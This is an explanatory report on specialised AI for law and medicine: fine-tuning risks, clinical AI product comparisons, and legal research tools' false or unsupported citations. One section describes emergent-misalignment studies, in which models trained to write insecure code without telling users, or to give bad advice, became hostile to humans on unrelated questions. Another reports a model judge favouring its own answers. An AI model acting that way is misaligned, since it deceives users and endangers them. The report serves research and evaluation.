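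Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to give false answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked which facts Google's PaLM 2 could already recall, then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets of short factual questions with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could have answered before. Stopping the training early prevented much of this loss of accuracy.

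A likely reason is that each unfamiliar example rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for, which teaches it to guess. In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that fine-tuning them on new people quickly damaged their memory of the old ones. Neither study counted fabricated citations in legal or medical documents, and continued pretraining on billions of words may behave differently from fine-tuning on short questions. Still, both studies are a good reason not to use fine-tuning to load a firm's case files or a hospital's drug list into a model.

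### Rules that change after training

The experiments for the larger SaulLM models ran from February to May 2024, so those models predate the 2026 change to English tenancy law. British legislation made up 0.19 billion of the 520 billion tokens collected, about 0.04%.

Medical advice goes out of date gradually. When Google asked MedGemma how to treat a man with advanced lung cancer and a particular genetic mutation, the model recommended the drug osimertinib. An oncologist who reviewed the answer accepted it as correct, but noted that newer combinations, such as osimertinib with chemotherapy, had shown better results than osimertinib alone. MedGemma's confident explanation did not mention these options.

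Even retraining may not remove an outdated rule, because it still appears in thousands of older judgments and articles in the training data. He et al. acknowledge that their method deals mainly with static knowledge, and they plan to add retrieval for information that changes.

### When bad advice spreads beyond its field

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the field it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, a language model judged about 20% of its answers harmful or hostile to humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. An expanded version of the paper, published in January 2026, reports rates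 of up to 50%.

Training on wrong professional advice has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the effect in GPT-4o after training it on incorrect advice in fields that included health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trace it to a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with villainous characters. The model seems to learn from the bad advice what kind of speaker it is supposed to be.

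The purpose of the examples matters as well as their content. When Betley's team used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

The researchers made nearly all of this advice wrong on purpose, which makes it very different from an ordinary set of legal or medical examples. A law firm's old memos, for instance, are mostly right, and most of their errors are unintentional. When the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect advice, harmful behaviour appeared only when at least 25% to 75% of the examples were wrong, depending on the field. A few hundred good examples reversed it. The rates of 20% and 40% come from questions chosen to bring out the problem, so they do not predict how often a user would meet it.

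The danger is greater for a developer who trains a model on advice from internet forums, or on thousands of unchecked examples written by a weak model. Tests in the field the model was trained on could miss the damage, so the developer should also compare its answers to unrelated questions before and after training.

### When training is worth the cost

Training makes most sense when an organisation has a large amount of material that general-purpose models have not seen. Google's microscope images are the best example. A law firm's collection of contracts might also qualify if the task is to sort clauses by the firm's own categories, since those categories are stable and appear nowhere else. To find out what a particular contract says, the firm would do better to search the collection than to train a model on it.

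A small model that runs on an organisation's own computers is another good candidate for specialised training. Hospitals may be unable to send records to an outside company, and they may not need the most capable model for a narrow task. MedGemma 4B required about one five-hundredth as much computation as the most expensive model in Google's 2025 comparison. LegalOne suggests that training can make up for some of the difference in size, but it will not close the whole gap on hard questions. MedGemma 1.5 scored 16.4% on MedXpertQA, compared with 78.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

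Training also helps with unusual formats. MedGemma 1.5 improved on laboratory reports after training on similar ones, and both models in Jeong and colleagues' pairs did well on clinical notes after being fine-tuned for the task. In these cases the model learns how to do the task, and the facts it needs are in the document it is given.

Training on less common languages and small legal systems could plausibly help, but this has been tested less. General-purpose models have been trained on far less Estonian law than American law, so further training has more to add. But less text is available to train on, and a single reform can make much of it obsolete.

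Before paying for specialised training, an organisation should give the base model a carefully chosen prompt and access to current documents, and measure how well it does on real examples of the work. It can then train a copy of the model on some of the remaining examples and test both versions on a set that neither has seen, each with its own best prompt. It will need to repeat the comparison whenever a better general-purpose model comes out, because that model may do the job without the training.

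## Clinical AI products compared with general-purpose models

Two studies released in June 2026 compared clinical AI products with general-purpose models and reached opposite results. In the first, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the second, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of models from the same three companies. The studies used different questions, graders and product versions, and both mainly compared answer quality. A third study, updated in July, counted severe errors, and the clinical products made fewer.

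OpenEvidence is an American company whose assistant answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar assistant from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the clinical reference work UpToDate. Both assistants rely heavily on retrieval, but neither company discloses which model it uses or how it trained that model. Outsiders therefore cannot compare these specialist products with their base models.

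### The NYU study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They switched to newer models and added a test with real questions from clinicians for the version that *Nature Medicine* published on 12 June 2026. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists the published scores on the first two tests, and the journal's *Peer Review File* gives the scores on the third.

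| System | MedQA (500 exam questions) | HealthBench (500 prompts, out of 100) | Real queries (100, marked 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

Claude answered three more of the 500 exam questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. The gap is much wider on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote a list of scoring criteria for each conversation, and a model checks the answer against that list.

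An anonymous reviewer of the first version objected that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge on a benchmark OpenAI had made, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the top performers. The reviewer also pointed out that both question sets were public, so the models might have seen them in training, and that no physician had graded any answers. Vishwanath's team replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also the models being tested. The team then added the real queries and agreed to treat them as the study's main evidence.

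Clinicians at NYU Langone had put these 100 queries to the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians marked the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. All 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical products, which did about as well as Google's AI search summary. Part of the difference was in presentation, as OpenEvidence's lowest mark was 2.84 for clarity. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful or invented content.

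UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general-purpose models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. How to interpret UpToDate's score of 3.17 depends on how the physicians marked those refusals. If each refusal got the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.68, higher than Gemini's score.

The MedQA exam comparison probably uses old answers from the clinical products but general-purpose models from February 2026. The team queried OpenEvidence in September 2025 and UpToDate in November 2025, then both again in February 2026, yet both products have exactly the same MedQA scores in the published paper as in the December 2025 preprint. Reusing the old answers would favour the general-purpose models. The real queries should not have this problem, because the team added them later. ChatLaw's developers made a similar comparison with an old version of GPT-4, but that favoured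 the specialist product.

### The study of OpenEvidence's own queries

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They recruited 149 US physicians to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialties. On each of five measures, the physicians chose the better answer or said the two were about equal.

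The study's main measure is the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. If physicians compare systems A and B 100 times, and prefer A 45 times, prefer B 15 times and rate them equal 40 times, A's win difference is 45 − 15 = 30 points and B's is −30. These numbers are close to the actual accuracy results for OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5. The study then averages each system's win differences against the other three systems.

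| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the preferences were mild, and the lead fell to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better".

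The table covers physicians who saw the answers without citations. They still had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources, so they presumably judged this from the guidelines and studies named in the text. Among physicians who saw citations, OpenEvidence's lead rose to 59.3 points on source quality and 59.7 on ease of checking. Citations are a large part of what OpenEvidence offers, but they may also have helped physicians recognise it.

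### Why the results differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | NYU Langone's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence; Claude Opus 4.6 reworded them lightly |
| Graders | 12 physicians, no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Grading | Each answer marked alone | Two answers compared |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
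| Web search for these models | On | On |
| Access to clinical products | By hand, through their websites | Through a programming interface |
| Answer length | Not adjusted | Not adjusted, but analysed separately |
| Grader agreement beyond chance (1 = perfect) | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Company ties | Senior author consults for Google | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the graders |

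Each set of real questions came from people who had chosen one kind of product, clinical or general-purpose, and doctors may ask different tools different questions. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, says in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) that NYU's doctors asked short questions and that the other study's questions were far longer. But Feng and colleagues publish a random sample of 20 of their questions, and every one is a single sentence or phrase.

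The choice of questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, where language models graded the answers, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2. In Feng's study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The two teams drew different samples and tested different versions, but the reversal suggests that the grading method matters a great deal.

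Answer length also affected the grades. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which helps to explain why it came last. When its answer was longer, its win difference on accuracy was about zero. A longer answer is not necessarily more accurate, so physicians may have been giving credit for thoroughness. OpenEvidence was the only system that physicians preferred (by 17.2 points) on accuracy when its answer was shorter. A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of answers across systems, but the NYU team declined because both are part of what a doctor gets from the product.

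Agreement between physicians was low in both studies. In Feng's study, two physicians judging the same pair of answers gave ratings within one point of each other on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% expected by chance. An average over hundreds of such judgments can still be informative, but one physician's opinion of one answer is weak evidence.

The participants in Feng's study may also be unrepresentative. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders gave the product a 33.8-point lead on accuracy and the others gave it a 22.6-point lead, so familiarity explains some, but not most, of the preference.

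### The companies' objections and interests

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the NYU study. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's three main criticisms: that general-purpose models had already been exposed to the benchmark questions and answers, that HealthBench largely rewards style, and that the NYU team added the real queries only after reviewers objected. To illustrate the criticism about style, the company showed an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header.

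The first two criticisms are reasonable, and the peer reviewers had raised similar ones. But memorised answers cannot explain the result on the real queries, which were never public. Adding a better test at reviewers' request is also a normal part of peer review. Kucharski points out that in 2025 OpenEvidence itself announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination. In the NYU study, it got about one in ten questions of that type wrong.

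*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest. The company claims that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The preprint lists his consulting work for Google, whose model came first on the real queries, and his shares in several companies.

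The rival study began as a response to the NYU paper. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached researchers three days after that paper came out, and that they published their results less than two weeks later. None of them is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also released all the questions, answers and ratings, whereas the NYU team published only sample queries. These precautions protect the analysis from bias, but the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which still gives its product an advantage.

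### Preference is not an error rate

A win difference shows which answers physicians preferred, not how many were wrong. If every answer from system A contained a small mistake and every answer from system B a dangerous one, A could win every comparison and still have an error rate of 100%. If both systems were always right and equally good, both would score zero. A system's score also depends on which systems it is compared with. The four scores in each row of Feng's table add up to zero apart from rounding, so replacing GPT-5.5 with a stronger system would lower OpenEvidence's score even if its answers stayed the same.

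The physicians also did not check the answers against a reference. They took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five measures, which left little time to look anything up. Specialists often notice a false statement without checking it, but they may miss one that sounds plausible or reflects a guideline that has recently changed.

The NOHARM benchmark, introduced by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues in 2025, comes closer to measuring an error rate because physicians decided in advance which actions would be harmful in each case. Palmer reports results from a July 2026 update, after four companies gave the researchers direct access to their products. The clinical products from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. Most of these errors were omissions. The differences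 among the four clinical products were not statistically significant, although Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

This is the best evidence in favour of the clinical products, because an academic group designed the test and it measures harm instead of preference. However, the test used only written cases and did not include UpToDate Expert AI.

Citations need to be checked separately. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims, so the rate of unsupported citations is unknown.

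### How well models judge medical answers

Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers. They compared each judge's ranking with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Four systems make six pairs, so the five measures give 30 pairs. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

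| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Random guessing would match about 15 of the 30. The judges usually agreed with the physicians on the best system, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, where physicians had rated it well behind the others. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, which is a reason for caution about the NYU study's panel of three similar models.

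Some of these mismatches matter little. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini differed by only 0.6 points, so a judge that ranked the two in the opposite order made only a small error. The judges also used minimal reasoning and had no scoring criteria, and they might do better with more reasoning and explicit criteria.

Model judges do much better when physicians have already decided what a good answer must contain. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to judge whether answers met specific criteria, such as calculating a particular risk score correctly. The model's decisions matched the majority of three physicians in 94.5% of 1,296 cases, while individual physicians matched a reference based on their colleagues' decisions 92.3% of the time. Both did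 worse when judging whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The check covered answers from only one model, and it cannot rule out that the judge misses the same errors as the models it marks.

Longer answers score higher even under this kind of marking. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more or less detail, scores rose by about 0.058 out of 1 for every extra 1,000 characters.

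### Later comparisons

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) compares Doctorina, a Polish-language assistant for patients, with general-purpose models and physicians. Who runs a test can greatly affect its results, and this study's team included Doctorina's co-founder, its clinical lead and several of its developers. Clinicians from outside the company wrote 150 invented cases, and a language model played the patients in text conversations. Doctorina gave the expected diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight physicians, working without reference material in a single session of about six hours, averaged 57.0%.

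Doctorina's lead over Kimi could be due to chance, and Claude scored slightly higher than Doctorina on choosing tests and treatment. In a second run of Doctorina, its lead over Claude on diagnosis was no longer statistically significant, and Claude was clearly ahead on treatment. The graders could see which system had produced each answer, and they marked the general-purpose models in a separate round. Those models were told only, "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient."

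Doctorina is still interesting because its makers disclose which models it uses. Its main "doctor" role uses OpenAI's o3, and other roles use GPT-5 and smaller models, all from 2025. A workflow that could bring these up to the level of models a year newer would be valuable. However, the team did not test o3 and GPT-5 on the same cases without the workflow, so they have not shown that it does this.

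Zhao and colleagues at Chinese hospitals, universities and a computing centre published their benchmark in November 2026. It tests OpenEvidence, the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 and eight general-purpose models on 1,536 items in Chinese. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it contains any of the listed dangerous errors.

| Type of question | OpenEvidence | Baichuan-M4 | Best general-purpose model |
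|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical case with the question stated | 0.363 (7th) | 0.658 (1st) | 0.453 (2nd) |
| Laboratory report, problem not stated | 0.447 (1st) | 0.374 (2nd) | 0.345 (3rd) |
| All items, including guideline questions | 0.449 (2nd) | 0.563 (1st) | 0.446 (3rd) |

All ten systems answered at least 311 of the 319 multiple-choice questions on guidelines correctly. They differed more in how well they applied the guidelines, and their ranking changed with the task. OpenEvidence did best when it had to work out what was wrong from a laboratory report, but six systems beat it on cases that stated the question.

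The two medical systems scored highest overall, though OpenEvidence led the best general-purpose model by only 0.003. The comparison leaves out Claude and Gemini, and the team tested the general-purpose models without retrieval. Some criteria also required an answer to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt did not ask for one, so an answer with the right conclusion could lose points for not naming its source.

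### What the dispute settles about specialisation

Clinical products do not always give better answers than a general-purpose model with web search, as the NYU physicians' marks show. But they are still useful even with the strongest general-purpose models available, since OpenEvidence did better in Feng's study and four clinical products made fewer severe errors on NOHARM.

These results don't show that medical training makes a model better, because OpenEvidence's advantage could come from its choice of sources, hidden instructions, answer layout or underlying model. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization". They gave the general-purpose models little clinical instruction, so a hospital that added good instructions and its own guidelines to one of those models might close much of the gap.

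Researchers could compare the systems by putting the same questions, from both NYU and OpenEvidence, to current versions of each, and having specialists check the answers against the evidence and count the errors. Testing the model inside a clinical product with and without the product's sources and instructions would show what the specialisation adds. This second test requires the companies' cooperation. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company will grant researchers access case by case, and only if it can be "very vocal" about how they run their tests.

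Some doctors use both kinds of tool for different tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Neither June study tested this approach, or whether either kind of tool improves doctors' decisions.

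## Legal and academic search tools tested for false and unsupported citations

Legal and academic search tools usually cite real documents, because they retrieve text before they answer, but the documents often don't support the answer. In a 2024 test, leading legal products gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. In a stricter test from October 2026, the best general-purpose model with search tools gave complete and properly sourced answers to 42.9% of legal research questions.

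### Case law from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well general-purpose models could answer questions about case law without a search tool. They drew cases at random from the US district courts, appeals courts and Supreme Court. The easiest task was to say whether a case existed. Harder tasks were to state its holding (the legal point the court decided) or how it related to another case as precedent.

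On questions whose answers could be checked against court records, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88% of the time, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between. The often-quoted range of 69% to 88% comes from an earlier version of the paper, which did not include GPT-4. The models did better on recent and prominent cases. A random sample contains many obscure cases, so these rates overstate how often a model would be wrong about a landmark decision.

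The team had no list of correct answers for holdings, so it compared two outputs and looked for contradictions. A model that repeats a mistake passes this test. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the stated holdings by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

Newer models invent fewer cases, but the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025 the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation with that GPT-4o version and a 49% chance with GPT-5.1. The team counted only citations that matched no case or attached the wrong name to a real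 one, so real cases that did not support the claim would add to these figures.

### The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval solves the problem. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. In one, the team requested a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The team registered the questions in advance, so it could not select only those the tools got wrong.

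A response counted as a hallucination if any part of it was false or if it cited a source for a claim the source did not support. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations, counted as incomplete. Another grader independently marked a sample of the responses and agreed with the original marks 85.4% of the time.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
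| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

Ask Practical Law AI had an overall hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it answered so few questions. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, which made them more likely to include a false statement.

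The team put the same questions to GPT-4 without a search tool. *Best AI Tools for Legal Research in 2026*, a software vendor's guide, gives GPT-4's hallucination rate in the study as 43%. Westlaw's product appears to have run on GPT-4, so the difference between that rate and Westlaw's 33% roughly measures how much retrieval and the rest of the product helped. The comparison is imprecise because the team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it guess more often. When the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

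### A real case cited for the opposite of its holding

One of Westlaw's errors concerned *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud owed the banks. Federal law reduces the debt by the value of any part of the lost property that the victim gets back. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the claim that a lender gets back part of the loan money when it receives the house that secured the loan. The Court had held the opposite. The banks had lost money, so only money counted as a return, and they received none until they sold the houses.

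Suppose a bank lends $200,000, takes back a house worth $150,000 and sells it a year later for $100,000. The offender still owes $50,000 under Westlaw's version of the rule, but $100,000 under the Court's.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes Thomson Reuters's complaint that the team had used Ask Practical Law AI to research statutes and judgments, which was not its purpose. LawNext (2024) also wrote that this appeared to undercut the study. The objection was fair, since Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. But Thomson Reuters had refused the team access to AI-Assisted Research three times. It granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research then produced about twice as many hallucinations as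 Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, in which lawyers graded hundreds of answers to real research questions, found about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions, and that their rates do not estimate errors in everyday use. They chose them to test the companies' claims to have avoided or eliminated hallucinations, and they note that only the companies know what customers ask. Each figure may be right for its own questions, but the company's reply includes no questions or answers that an outsider could check.

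LexisNexis responded that it had promised linked citations free of hallucination, "not perfection". Westlaw's answer about *Robers* could meet the same promise, since the case it cited is real. Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw, proposes in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* replacing "hallucination" with "error", because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. The change would make advertising clearer but would not alter the error counts.

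The products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the Stanford results to current versions, but notes that a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel.

### How retrieval goes wrong

Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each product retrieved with the answer it gave, and found failures at every stage.

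Sometimes the search returned the wrong passage. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", which is a different concept. Other searches failed because they ran before the legal issue had been identified. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

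A relevant passage can come from an overruled case. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching a car for a driver's documents, as good law, and cited *People v. Lopez* as support, although *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because its software removed such citations after the model had written the answer. This left readers without a link to check a claim that was especially likely to be false.

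A search can also return law from the wrong court or jurisdiction. One question was what workers must prove in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, if an employer punishes them for taking medical leave. Lexis+ AI answered that the court had not settled the matter. It cited the court's recent and controlling decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen*, but gave older rulings by lower courts equal weight.

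The model may misread a passage even when it is given the right one. A judgment about the online game Second Life describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer, that it would recognise players' rights in what they created. Westlaw's tool attributed that position to the court.

The model may also accept a false premise in the question. In a trial run before the main test, the team asked Ask Practical Law AI a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

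The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| False premise accepted | 6% | 0% | 3% |

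Lexis+ AI mainly failed to find the right material, while Westlaw mainly misread what it found. A more capable model might therefore have fixed much of Westlaw's problem, but Lexis+ AI also needed better search. The team had to infer these causes, because it could see which documents each product retrieved but not which passages the model received.

### When the right authority is missing

When a search finds nothing that supports a claim, the model should abstain. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out its holding, and the model has to pick the right holding from a list. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these".

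Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in those 1,670 passages, at rates from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did best, to 86% for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91% in its wrong picks. Most of the models were small, cheap and run on low reasoning settings, so the leading models of December 2026 may do better.

Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the 1,670 passages. Its caution also led it to answer "none" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list, compared with under 8% for every general-purpose model. The number of wrong citations halved when Gemini's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed with it. The remaining passages were left for a person to review.

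### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers

*VLAIR* (October 2025), by the AI testing company Vals AI, is the most direct comparison of legal products, a general-purpose model with web search, and lawyers. Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions from large law firms to three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT. It collected the products' answers in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions with any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

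The four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up half of the score, and both ChatGPT and the average of the three legal products were at 80%. The quality of the sources made up another 40%, and the legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT on it. ChatGPT led on sources only for questions about the latest information, probably because it searched the open web.

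Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with minor errors could still get two, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. Vals gives no separate rate for fabricated or unsupported citations.

The lawyers lost some marks for being brief. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations because they barely explained the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers understood that this meant selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took the question to be about property sales.

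LawNext (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which have long dominated American legal research, did not opt in to Vals's October study and that vLex, another large provider, withdrew. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, so a company that expects a bad result can keep it out of the report. LexisNexis had also withdrawn Lexis+ AI from Vals's first study, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That study tested products from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents. The October results therefore cover three smaller companies and OpenAI, at least one of which was a customer of Vals.

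### Tests published in 2026

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested Westlaw and Lexis again on a narrower task. Lawyers often need to know which of the 50 states have a particular rule, and both companies sell tools meant to find out. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had built, scored 83%.

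The two commercial tools tended to make different mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it said that Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, citing unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but missed 71% of the rules, so a lawyer using it to list the states with a given rule would get a list that looked complete but left out most of them.

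Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut the background information. The official tables also had gaps. For example, they omitted five states for a type of programme that helps unemployed people start a business. After the team corrected such gaps, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The team did not make the same corrections for Westlaw and Lexis, so the scores for those two tools may be too low.

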